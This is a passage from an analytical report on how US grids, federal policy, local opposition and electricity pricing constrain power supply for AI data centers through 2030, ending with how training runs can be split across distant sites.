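Restarting closed nuclear reactors does add supply. Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa have a combined capacity of about 2.25 GW. The owner of Palisades originally aimed to restart it by the end of 2025, while the targets for Crane and Duane Arnold are 2027 and early 2029. The government has supported Palisades with a $1.52 billion loan and Crane with a $1 billion loan. Federal backing probably mattered more at Palisades than at Crane, whose owner had announced the restart and sold the power to Microsoft more than a year before it received the loan. The Crane loan mostly reduced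 the cost of a project already under way.

Loans can also help with delivery. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines owned by the utility American Electric Power. Upgrading an existing route avoids much of the dispute over where to put a new one, though the utility still needs equipment and workers.

President Trump ordered faster federal permits for large data centers and their power infrastructure in July 2025. The order is most useful for projects that cross federal land or need an interstate gas pipeline. New Mexico controlled Project Jupiter's air permits and access to state land, so the order would have done little for either, though the project's gas pipeline did need a federal review.

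The Energy Department has also offered its own land to developers. In July 2025 it chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It had initially aimed to have data centers running on federal land by the end of 2027. A federal site can avoid some local zoning disputes, but it still needs a power supply. Permits and land therefore add no power capacity by themselves, and crediting them with the power plants they assist would often count the same capacity twice.

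| Federal tool | Main effect | Capacity | First power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM emergency purchase | adds supply if new plants win; charges large loads | 0.6–6.8 GW | June 2028 target |
| Fast tracks in PJM and MISO | move plants up the queue | about 37 GW | by mid-2029 for PJM's newest track |
| Emergency orders | keep old plants open | about 4.3 GW under the 2025 orders | immediate |
| Reactor restarts | add supply | 2.25 GW | Palisades first, then 2027 and 2029 |
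| Loans | lower cost and risk | overlaps with reactor restarts | depends on the project |
| Faster permits | shorten federal reviews | none of their own | depends on the project |
| Federal land | provides sites | none of its own | original target: end of 2027 |

### Whether these measures can work by 2030

The United States had 15 to 22 GW of AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, and EPRI expects just over 50 GW by 2030, so AI would need another 28 to 35 GW. In the best case for federal rules, data centers would get half of the 37 GW from the fast tracks, or about 18 GW, in line with Gramlich's estimate of their share of demand growth. On-site plants could supply another 12 GW by the end of 2028 if their capacity doubles each year, the minimum growth Holbrook and colleagues expect. Together these would supply about 30 GW, which is within the range needed, before counting reactor restarts,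 ordinary new power plants or data centers that use spare capacity.

Federal measures also need to help only enough data center projects that developers can power the rest themselves. On this view, PJM's smaller purchase is good news because it suggests that planners were preparing for a lot of demand that wasn't coming.

That reasoning is persuasive for EPRI's forecast but much less so for faster growth. Reaching Ostrovsky's 100 GW would take another 78 to 85 GW, and the fast-tracked plants would provide less than half of that even if all their capacity went to AI. Fast-tracked projects can also fail or finish late.

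The reforms' timetable is the best evidence that they are coming too late. The earliest likely ruling on PJM's new process will come almost 17 months after Wright's request. If AI's power demand grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, it will more than double in that time. Projects entering PJM's first combined review would then have less than two years to build before 2030.

PJM would also still be short of power in winter. The newest fast track might add 4 GW of dependable capacity if its 20 places went to gas plants of the minimum size. Together with the plants PJM already plans, that would nearly close its 22 GW gap for 2030 in summer if everything came online in time, but in winter the two together would add only 11 or 12 GW. Lower demand forecasts should narrow the gap, but PJM would still have little room for more data centers that need firm power on the coldest mornings.

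Interim service has the best chance of making a large difference before 2030, because data centers can use it without waiting for a new power plant or transmission line. SPP already has permission to offer it, and PJM could have it in 2027 for data centers without their own power plants. Its value to AI developers depends on how many hours a year they would have to cut their power use, and by how much.

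## How much spare capacity the grid has for data centers that can cut their use

The American grid probably has room for tens of gigawatts of new data centers if they can cut their use during the few dozen hours a year when demand is highest. Researchers at Duke University put the figure at 76 GW, about twice what AI would need to reach EPRI's forecast for 2030. But their estimate doesn't account for congested power lines, and in the worst hours it requires deeper cuts than AI data centers have made in field trials.

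### Why much of the grid is idle

Because utilities size the grid for a peak that may come on one freezing morning or hot afternoon, some of it is idle at other times. The load factor measures how evenly customers use a grid:

load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

Suppose a region's demand is 60 GW for 20 hours of the day and 100 GW for the other four. The average is 66.7 GW, so the load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) is 67 percent. New data centers drawing a constant 10 GW would raise the peak to 110 GW, and the region would need 10 GW more capacity. If they shut down for the four peak hours, the peak would stay at 100 GW and the load factor would rise to 75 percent.

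Real American grids are less evenly used than this, and their highest peaks last only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found load factors of 43 to 61 percent, averaging 53 percent. Customers pay for power plants even when the plants are idle, so selling power to a data center that avoids the peak can lower everyone's cost per kilowatt-hour.

### The Duke estimate

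Norris and his coauthors used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 of the largest balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each area. These areas account for 95 percent of peak demand in the continental United States. The calculation went as follows:

1. Find each area's highest summer and winter demand over the nine years, and treat these as the most it can serve in each season.
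2. Add a constant new load to every hour.
3. Whenever the total exceeds the seasonal limit, cut the new load by the excess.
4. Add up a year's cuts and divide by the energy the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. Average the result over the nine years.
5. Adjust the size of the new load until this average reaches a chosen level, such as 0.25 percent.

| Share of yearly energy cut | New load that fits | Equivalent full hours | Hours with some cut | Average length of a cut |
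|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A year has 8,760 hours, so losing 0.25 percent of the year's energy equals shutting down completely for about 22 hours. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial. Data centers need to cut only the amount by which demand exceeds the limit. The average cut is about 26 percent of the new load. The cut is at most 10 percent in 24 of the 85 hours and more than half in about 12.

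These demands are modest compared with those of existing programs that pay customers to use less power at peak times. In Latitude Media's *The potential for flexible data centers*, Norris says such programs typically require cuts of 1 to 2 percent. Two large California utilities can interrupt some customers for up to 180 hours a year.

At the 0.25 percent level, PJM has the most room, 13.3 GW, followed by MISO with 11.6 GW, SPP with 7.7 GW and ERCOT with 6.5 GW. If AI data centers took half of the national total, they would get 38 GW. They need another 28 to 35 GW to reach EPRI's forecast for 2030, and about 80 GW to reach Ostrovsky's.

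### Where the estimate could be wrong

The calculation compares total demand with a regional limit and doesn't simulate power flow through individual lines. A new campus could leave PJM's total demand within its limit and still overload the local substation. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result is not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can add. In *Data Centers, Flexibility, and the Architecture of the Grid*, the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem also cautions that planners still need to study transmission and reserves, but finds it plausible that small, well-timed cuts save a lot of capacity.

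The Duke method also assumes that power plants can always meet the highest demand of the past nine years. PJM's riskiest hours are cold ones when some gas plants fail, so it could run short even when demand is below the record. On the other hand, the method leaves out the reserves that grid operators keep above past peaks, which could leave room for more load. Those reserves are unlikely to help much in PJM, where NERC expects them to fall far below their target by 2030.

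The depth of the cuts may be a bigger problem. If demand returned to its record peak, the new load would have to shut down entirely. A 1 GW data center that can cut its use by only a quarter would still add 0.75 GW to that peak. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) write in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that cuts of roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. The Duke figures don't support this, because 25 percent is only the average cut. Fitting 98 GW would take cuts of more than a quarter for about 71 hours a year, and of more than half for 22 of those hours.

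PJM may need more than flexibility. Latitude Media's *A status update on data center flexibility* reports that PJM expects its peak to grow by about 32 GW by 2030, almost entirely because of data centers, well above the 23.6 GW that would fit with a 1 percent cut. New power plants would help. NERC, which counts some of them, expects PJM to fall short by an average of 6.8 GW during ten hours of 2029. Cutting power use at 32 GW of new data centers by about a fifth would cover that average shortage. Making up PJM's full 22 GW reserve shortfall would require cutting more than two-thirds of the new load, though only in rare emergencies.

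All new load must also share the 76 GW of spare capacity, including factories and electric vehicles, and plant closures would reduce it. A proposed training run across 23 sites would use some of it, because the run relies on spare gas plants that are part of the same headroom. In Texas, NERC counts on being able to cut large loads by up to 53.1 GW in 2030, but by the Duke method the state has room for only 14.7 GW of new load with a 1 percent cut. Unless Texas builds many more power plants, its data centers could face much longer cuts.

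Grid operators also have to be sure that the cuts will happen. According to Energy Central's *Is data center flexibility a 'regulatory fiction'?*, PJM's independent market monitor warned in November 2025 that PJM can't control individual data centers the way it controls power plants, though ERCOT can. In the monitor's modeling, capacity costs could rise from about $400 million to over $5.4 billion if 10 percent of new AI load failed to cut its use when needed. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but the risk is smaller where the operator can disconnect a site remotely, as in SPP.

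Even reliable flexibility wouldn't remove the need for new power plants. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* describes a second Duke study, by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, which modeled how utilities would build over the next decade. If data centers left the grid entirely in the most expensive 1 or 2 percent of hours, utilities would build up to 15 percent less new gas capacity, a reduction of about 12 GW. If half of data centers' total demand were flexible throughout the year, utilities would build nearly 50 percent less. The model doesn't account for the availability that cloud customers require or the difficulty of enforcing cuts. The 12 GW reduction is much smaller than 76 GW, partly because the study covers what utilities would build to supply data centers all year, not just how much load fits under past peaks.

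### How a data center cuts its draw

The quickest way to cut power use is to slow the chips. The operator sets a lower power limit, and each chip reduces its voltage and clock speed. Colangelo and colleagues found that the Nvidia A100, rated at about 400 watts, slowed only a little when the limit was just below that level, but much more as the limit fell further.

Pausing work saves more power. The operator stores a training job's progress as a checkpoint so the job can resume from the same point. The operator can also keep the job running on fewer chips. In its trial, Colangelo's team sorted jobs into four tiers by the average slowdown users would accept over three to six hours: none, 10, 25 or 50 percent. Software then chose cuts that met the requested reduction in grid power without exceeding those limits.

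Inference that users are waiting for is harder to pause, but a company can send the requests to another region. The receiving site needs enough power and idle chips, which are expensive to keep. Moving the requests would not help if a winter storm covered both regions. Less of the work can be delayed if inference makes up a larger share of it. An EPRI estimate cited by Norris and colleagues puts inference at 60 percent of an AI model's yearly energy use, while Epoch AI estimated that it uses one-third of AI power.

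Batteries and backup generators let the chips run at full speed while the site draws less power from the grid. The Duke study counts this as curtailment because the grid gets the same relief. A 1 GW data center would need batteries holding at least 1.7 GWh to run without the grid for 1.7 hours, the average length of a curtailment. Longer shortages would probably require generators, which many of Meta's AI data centers don't have. Air permits may also limit how long diesel generators can run.

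Operators can also cool the building more before the peak and less during it. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that cooling uses 30 to 40 percent of a data center's energy. This method would reduce peak demand less at the newest AI sites, because cooling and all other overheads account for only about a sixth of a hyperscaler's total draw.

### What field trials have shown

Three trials of AI computing used software from the startup Emerald AI. Its employees wrote most of the resulting papers with partners such as Nvidia and EPRI.

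| Trial | Equipment | Cut | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 Nvidia A100 chips | 25% | 3 hours |
| London, emergency tests | 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, 130 kW | about 30% within 40 seconds, or 40% in about a minute | short emergencies |
| London, sustained tests | same cluster | 10–40% | 2–10 hours |
| Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago | 80 Nvidia H100 chips and 60 kW at each site | Ashburn chips limited to 375 watts, about half their rating | 3 hours |

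In Phoenix, the cluster reduced its power gradually over 15 minutes on two days of high regional demand, then returned to normal without a surge. No job slowed more than permitted, either on those days or in 33 experiments across the trial.

The London trial was more demanding. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that met more than 200 power targets without knowing in advance when jobs would start or finish. Some requests came with no warning. They simulated events such as a 2019 lightning strike and the surge in demand when British television viewers switch on their kettles during a football match. The trial ran for five days in December 2025, according to Engadget's *AI data centers could reduce power draw on demand, study says*.

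Moving work between regions had a smaller effect. When the Ashburn chips slowed, software sent some requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW, about 5 percent of that cluster's capacity. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although Williams and colleagues say they moved 10 percent of "live inference traffic." Real users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin.

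These results are good evidence that the software works on small clusters with a mix of jobs. But a gigawatt data center is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster, and its operator would have to coordinate cooling and electrical equipment as well as chips. The London system protected important jobs by slowing lower-priority ones. If a single training run filled the whole data center, the operator would have no lower-priority jobs to slow. Slowing only some of the chips would make the others wait at each step, so the operator would have to slow or pause the entire run.

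Large computing sites have made deeper cuts, but under easier conditions. Cryptocurrency miners, for example, have no users waiting for answers. One mining company in Texas at times cut its electricity use by 95 percent, and in one month it earned more from these cuts than from mining Bitcoin. Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several regions, including Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan.

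### What the cuts cost

SemiAnalysis estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity rents for $10 billion to $12 billion a year. Cutting use by 0.25 percent would cost $25 million to $30 million a year, while opening a month late would cost $830 million to $1 billion. Over seven years, the 0.25 percent cuts add up to 6.4 days of lost operation, so accepting them is worthwhile if it lets the data center open a week earlier. At 5 percent, the loss over seven years would be about 128 days, so the data center would need to open a little over four months earlier.

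Delay would still cost more than the cuts if computing were worth ten times as much, because both costs would rise together. This also holds under a much lower estimate of the cost of delay. The ROFR Coalition (2026), which opposes the process MISO and SPP use to choose builders for some power lines, told FERC that delayed transmission costs society $394 million to $749 million a year per gigawatt of data center demand. The coalition has an interest in a high estimate, but even the low end is 13 times the $30 million cost of the cuts.

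In *If only data centers would participate in demand response*, Mytton argues that data centers are still unlikely to take a meaningful part in demand response programs, which pay customers to reduce their electricity demand, and that academics who study the idea are out of touch with commercial realities. Past participation supports Mytton's prediction. Norris and colleagues note that few data centers have joined these programs, because the payments were small and breaking a service contract could mean penalties. In buildings shared by several companies, the owner also has to agree with tenants on who will cut back and who gets paid.

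Norris's team replies that faster grid connections give developers a much stronger incentive. In the second Duke study, data centers with 20 percent flexible demand would save up to $3 per megawatt-hour on electricity. For a one-gigawatt data center running all year, that is about $26 million, roughly what the 0.25 percent cuts would cost. So lower bills alone would give developers little reason to take part, but opening months earlier could be worth billions of dollars.

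A data center that can't slow its own work might pay other customers to use less. This adds capacity only if those customers make new cuts. In 2023, grid operators had already registered 33 GW of demand that customers could reduce, so paying for the same cuts again wouldn't make room for another data center.

### How non-firm service works in practice

SPP's temporary service for large loads is the clearest American example. According to CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, customers can connect in months instead of years, but SPP can cut them off before other customers in an emergency. Customers who are cut off can keep running on their own generation or storage. Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service* notes that the service is also open to customers whose dedicated power plants aren't finished.

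SPP says that a large load is less likely to be cut if a power plant is at the same location. It also offers a 90-day study for large loads that come with new or planned generation. Under a third option, still in development according to Modo Energy's *HILLGA*, customers would reduce their use in response to prices.

Texas has more experience with flexible customers. In 2022 ERCOT began an interim process for large loads that wanted to connect within two years, and proposed letting them connect more megawatts if it could control their use. By 2023 more than 750 MW of computing load, mostly cryptocurrency mining, had registered as controllable. ERCOT can direct these customers to reduce their use within agreed limits. PJM's monitor said PJM lacked this kind of control.

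In PJM, interim service still needs FERC's approval. Under a student's proposal described by the University of Chicago, data centers would get early connection in return for a binding commitment to cut their use in emergencies. They could later sell the same flexibility in PJM's capacity market.

SPP only received approval for its service in June, so there is little evidence yet of how often customers will lose power. The Duke figures give a rough guide if local lines aren't the limit. With 7.7 GW of flexible load in the region, customers would lose an average of 0.25 percent of their energy, and with 12 GW they would lose 1 percent. A developer who joins early may face more cuts as others connect, unless SPP adds power plants or the developer's firm service begins first.

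## How local opposition, electricity bills and energy policy slow new supply

Even data centers that can cut their power use at peak hours need sites, and many American towns now refuse to host them. Local bans have held up only about 2.3 GW by one count, but wider opposition may have blocked or delayed 7 to 20 GW in the first half of 2026. Many opponents blame data centers for rising electricity bills, and in the PJM region they have good evidence. Federal policy is also reducing future supply by ending tax credits for wind and solar power.

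### Ballot measures and moratoria

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All went against data centers except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 MW and five banned all data centers. Either kind of ban keeps out large AI training sites, which need hundreds of megawatts.

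Other measures are weaker, and several in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a project costing more than $450 million on a former industrial site now needs voters' approval, which they could still give. Ballotpedia describes a proposal for that site as an $8 billion, 800 MW campus.

Some governments have also adopted moratoria, which pause approvals while officials write rules. The *Q1 2026* report from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition, found proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states. According to MultiState, Maine's legislature passed one that would have lasted until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. New York has since launched the first statewide moratorium, which covers new hyperscale data centers.

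Business groups are fighting at least one local restriction in court, a rule in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that large projects must win a public vote before the city can grant them tax incentives. Voters approved the rule when a campus for Oracle and OpenAI was already under construction there, so it matters more for later projects.

Estimates of the effect vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that bans have delayed three projects totaling 2.3 GW, or 6 percent of the 38 GW that developers expect to bring online in 2027. Data Center Watch counts projects blocked or delayed by any kind of local opposition. It found 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that it found 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

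At $30 billion per gigawatt, the combined $198 billion would pay for 6.6 GW. But announced prices often seem to exclude chips. The Janesville proposal comes to $10 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the total would be about 20 GW. Some of these projects may still open, and others might never have found a customer.

Bans have affected so few projects partly because many towns passed them before anyone had proposed a data center. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes these early bans as a growing trend. They have little effect on developers today, but they leave fewer sites for later projects.

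### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can lower other customers' bills by spreading a utility's large fixed costs over more sales, but bills can rise if serving it adds too much to those costs. Suppose a utility spends $6 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 60 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed costs. A data center then buys another 10 TWh a year, a constant draw of about 1.1 GW. If serving it adds $0.5 billion a year of fixed costs, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.3 cents. If it adds $1.5 billion, the fixed cost rises to 10.7 cents.

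Where power is scarce, data centers can also raise the market price that everyone pays. In PJM's capacity auctions, all power plants in an area receive the same price, so extra demand makes existing capacity more expensive too. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. A household that uses 2 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $237 a year for capacity at the new price, compared with $21 at the old one. The new price would have been even higher without a temporary cap.

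PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. According to the news site BTW, PJM cautions that customers won't necessarily pay the full total, because some suppliers own capacity or have bought it under separate contracts.

Lahvis and her coauthors find that high prices have attracted too few new power plants. Permits and equipment shortages hold projects back, and the auction guarantees a price for only one year. This is more evidence against the optimists' claim that supply responds quickly to price, at least for power plants on the PJM grid. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to postpone its December auction because they say holding it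 as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

Shared grid upgrades also raise bills. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four large grids and estimated that data center growth led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centers paid 38 percent, and most of the rest fell on households. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) explains that many grids divide these costs according to past electricity use, and a data center that hasn't opened has none. Households in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio therefore help pay for upgrades that serve data centers in Virginia.

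### What the 2026 studies found

Researchers disagree about whether data centers have raised household bills, partly because they study different years and prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, compared American states. Developers may prefer states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make it look as if data centers had lowered prices. Watten's team therefore used only the differences in data center growth that they could predict from a 1947 plan for interstate highways, because that plan shouldn't affect today's electricity prices except through data centers.

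*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) linked the arrival of data centers to utilities' rates and investments. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimated what 42 utilities would have charged without new data centers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*).

Two other studies used simulations. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), models hourly wholesale markets, where utilities and other suppliers buy electricity. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, by Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), models Texas with all 38.9 GW of data centers that developers had announced for 2030.

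| Study | Place and period | Estimated effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–2024 | household rates 6% lower |
| Meeks and colleagues | US utilities, 2010–2024 | household rates 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Nordqvist | 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | household rates 0.17 cents per kWh higher, about 4% of the total rise |
| Kay and colleagues | US wholesale markets, by 2025 | wholesale prices 6.9% higher nationally, 15% in northern Virginia |
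| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 | household costs 1.64 cents per kWh higher from May to October |

The 6 percent reduction is the most surprising result and should be treated with some caution. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centers were built, although Watten's team used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. More importantly, the data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The team warns that limits on new supply could reverse the effect.

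Meeks and her coauthors find that electricity rates rise less where data centers lead to better use of the existing grid. This fits the idea that spreading fixed costs lowers bills, even though they find that rates rise on average.

Wholesale electricity makes up only 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, according to Arshad, so bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. The wholesale price increases estimated by the Dallas Fed would therefore add 2 to 3.5 percent to a typical American bill and 4.5 to 7.5 percent to one in northern Virginia, before any savings from spreading fixed costs.

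E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found growing demand usually came with smaller rate increases, except in the PJM region. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in July that household electricity prices in Virginia had risen by more than 13 percent in a year. From 2019 to 2024, they had risen at close to the national average. Data centers didn't cause all of these increases, but judging by the monitor's figures, they probably caused a substantial part.

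Electricity bills could rise next in Texas. In the 2030 simulation, a household there that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $16 more each month from May to October, mostly because of higher wholesale prices. Building a quarter of the announced data centers would still cause about 60 percent of the wholesale price increase, so households could pay noticeably more even if most of the projects are never built.

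### Making data centers pay

Some utilities now have a special tariff for large electricity users, meant to protect other customers. AEP Ohio makes data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less, according to WRI, an environmental research organization. A developer that reserved 1 GW and used half of it would pay for 850 MW.

Such tariffs probably speed up connections for serious projects, because they make speculative requests expensive. AEP Ohio's list of data center requests shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced the new terms. That left the utility with far fewer requests to study, though it doesn't prove that the remaining projects connected sooner. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, argues that special rates often don't cover the cost of new power plants or the power lines they need.

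Tariffs also have to account for data centers that cut their use at peak hours. Texas divides transmission costs according to demand at summer peaks, so a data center that uses less power then could avoid much of its share. If data centers paid none of these costs, the increase for households in the Texas simulation would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64.

Another answer is to make data centers bring their own power. Arshad reports that some states now require this, starting with Delaware in August. PJM's market monitor has proposed that new data centers sign 15-year contracts for new generation or pay for capacity bought separately for them. In the Texas simulation, letting developers build gas plants beside data centers cuts the increase in household electricity prices to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour and reduces the new transmission capacity needed from 27.2 GW to 5.4 GW.

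But a strict rule requiring developers to build their own power plants would slow some projects. Developers already do this when it is the fastest way to get power, so the rule would mainly affect those who could have connected to the grid sooner. They might wait five years if they needed a new gas turbine. On-site gas plants also produce noise and air pollution, which gives neighbors another reason to object.

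In March 2026 seven technology companies also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to protect other customers from the cost of their data centers. In July the White House widened the pledge to governors, utilities and data center developers, and said it now covered 80 percent of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses, according to the business school HEC Paris. That month a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways to charge data centers for their own costs, but would leave the decision to the states.

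The pledge doesn't directly speed up grid connections. It could help indirectly by reducing opposition, but the November votes show little sign of this. The pledge may also have started with the wrong companies, because the Harvard and Pennsylvania team found no discernible price increase from the large technology companies' own data centers, only from colocation sites. But technology companies also rent space in colocation sites, so their promises could matter there if they cover rented capacity.

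### Federal limits on wind and solar power

In July 2025 Congress voted to end the main federal tax credits for wind and solar plants early. A new plant now qualifies only if construction began by July 4, 2026, or it starts operating by the end of 2027. Plants that began construction in the first half of 2026 generally have until the end of 2030 to open. Because the construction deadline gave developers a reason to start early, much of the capacity lost to the change would have opened in the 2030s.

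Energy Innovation, a research group that supports clean energy, estimated that the law would reduce new generating capacity by 344 GW by 2035. The consulting firm Rhodium Group expected 53 to 59 percent less new clean capacity between 2025 and 2035 than under the old rules. At PJM's ratings of 13 percent for solar and 34 percent for onshore wind, those 344 GW would have provided about 45 GW of dependable capacity at peak hours if they were all solar, or 117 GW if they were all wind. Even 45 GW is more than the 28 to 35 GW that AI needs to reach EPRI's forecast for 2030, though other electricity users would also have drawn on it.

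In his July 2025 order on the credits, President Trump called wind and solar power expensive and unreliable. He argued that subsidies displaced plants that can run on demand, spoiled the landscape and made the country depend on supply chains controlled by foreign adversaries. The reliability argument is strongest in PJM, where the riskiest winter hours have little or no sun. It is weaker for data centers that have batteries or can cut their power use, and for developers who can't get a gas turbine soon. Congress kept the credits for batteries.

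Federal permits have also become harder to get. In July 2025 the Interior Department began sending decisions on wind and solar projects to its secretary's office for extra review. That December it halted work on five offshore wind farms totaling about 6 GW, citing national security. The largest, at 2.6 GW, is off Virginia, the state with the most data centers. Together they have more capacity than all the old plants that the Energy Department kept open with emergency orders in 2025. Judges let construction resume within weeks.

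Economists disagree about how much a slowdown in wind and solar would raise prices. *Trump’s Clean Energy Cuts Will “Nearly Double” Data Center Rate Hikes*, by Climate Power, a group campaigning against the cuts, quotes a Dallas Fed analysis that found slower growth in renewables could nearly double data centers' effect on inflation. That effect is small to begin with, at 0.13 percentage points in 2030 in one of the middle scenarios. HEC Paris reports that adding renewables would change average electricity prices little but make them less sensitive to the price of gas.

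### Whether opposition stops data centers or moves them

A town's ban usually leaves a developer with other places to build. Darbro reports that 67 percent of planned data centers are in rural areas and 39 percent are in areas that don't have one yet. But Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 adults in which rural residents were more worried about data centers than people in cities and suburbs.

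A town that welcomes data centers may have a grid too weak to supply them. Zhou and colleagues tested 5 GW of new demand at several places in Texas without any new power plants or lines. Near Houston, the grid fell short by 34.5 GWh over the six-month season, or about 0.2 percent of what the new data centers would use. Near Childress, in rural Texas, it fell short by 18,700 GWh, or about 85 percent. Adding generation, storage and transmission solved the problem in both places, and at Childress the investment was only about $250 million a year. The developer would still have to wait for the lines or build its own plant.

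Moving also delays the project, because the developer has to find new land and apply for new permits. A company with several sites under way can cope with the delay more easily than one that depends on a single campus.

Statewide bans would be much harder to avoid, especially in states that already have many data centers. New York's moratorium leaves Texas, Virginia and Ohio open, but in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Ohio has more than 200 data centers and lies within PJM, where developers already face a power shortage. A ban in Ohio could send large projects to other regions, which would reduce pressure on PJM but lengthen queues elsewhere.

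## How one training run can be split between distant sites

A developer who can't find a single place with gigawatts to spare could train one model across several smaller sites instead. This looks feasible even when the sites are thousands of kilometers apart. In October 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov published a design through Epoch AI that spreads a 10 GW run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, with communication between sites adding at most 5 percent to the training time. But the run would use as much electricity as it would on one campus, and about 7 of the 10 GW would come from the PJM grid, where a power shortage looks most likely.

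### What happens in a training step

A language model's parameters are the numbers that determine which token it predicts next. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run the model on a batch of text and measure the loss, or how far its predictions are from the real next tokens. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradients, one number for each parameter. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradients, averaged over the batch, to update the parameters.

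With data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and all make the same update. Suppose site A has 60 percent of the chips and processes 60 percent of the text, while site B processes the rest. If the gradient for some parameter averages 2 at site A and 1 at site B, the combined gradient is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A single site with all the text would compute the same gradient, apart from rounding, so splitting the batch doesn't make the model worse, though it does make training slower.

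Developers also divide the model itself, giving different chips different layers (pipeline parallelism) or different parts of the same matrix multiplication (tensor parallelism). The chips must then exchange intermediate results many times in each training step. This works inside a building, but *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training with spare power at scattered sites, describes pipeline parallelism as inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks. Sevilla and Troynikov use these methods only within each site and data parallelism between sites.

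### How the sites combine their gradients

The design joins the 23 sites in a ring because, if they all sent their gradients to one central site, its links would have to carry 22 full sets at once. Each site cuts its gradients into 23 pieces, and each site is responsible for totaling one piece. Running sums for that piece travel toward the responsible site from both directions, and every site on the way adds its own numbers. The responsible site then sends the total back both ways.

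All 23 pieces move at the same time, so every link stays in use. Each link carries roughly one full set of gradients in each direction. Adding sites to the ring increases the delay but barely changes the traffic on each link.

### How large a batch can be

The more text the sites process between exchanges, the less the exchanges slow them down. But increasing the batch, which is the text processed for each training step, helps only up to a point. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model, so doubling the batch improves the estimate and the model needs about half as many steps. In a very large batch, the estimate is already good, so most of the extra text adds little.

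Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this limit with a critical batch size:

data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data to reach a given loss, while a run at a tenth of that size needs only 10 percent more than the minimum. Bergsma's team trained about 400 models and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data, not on model size. It grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, a relationship that *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes as the standard finding.

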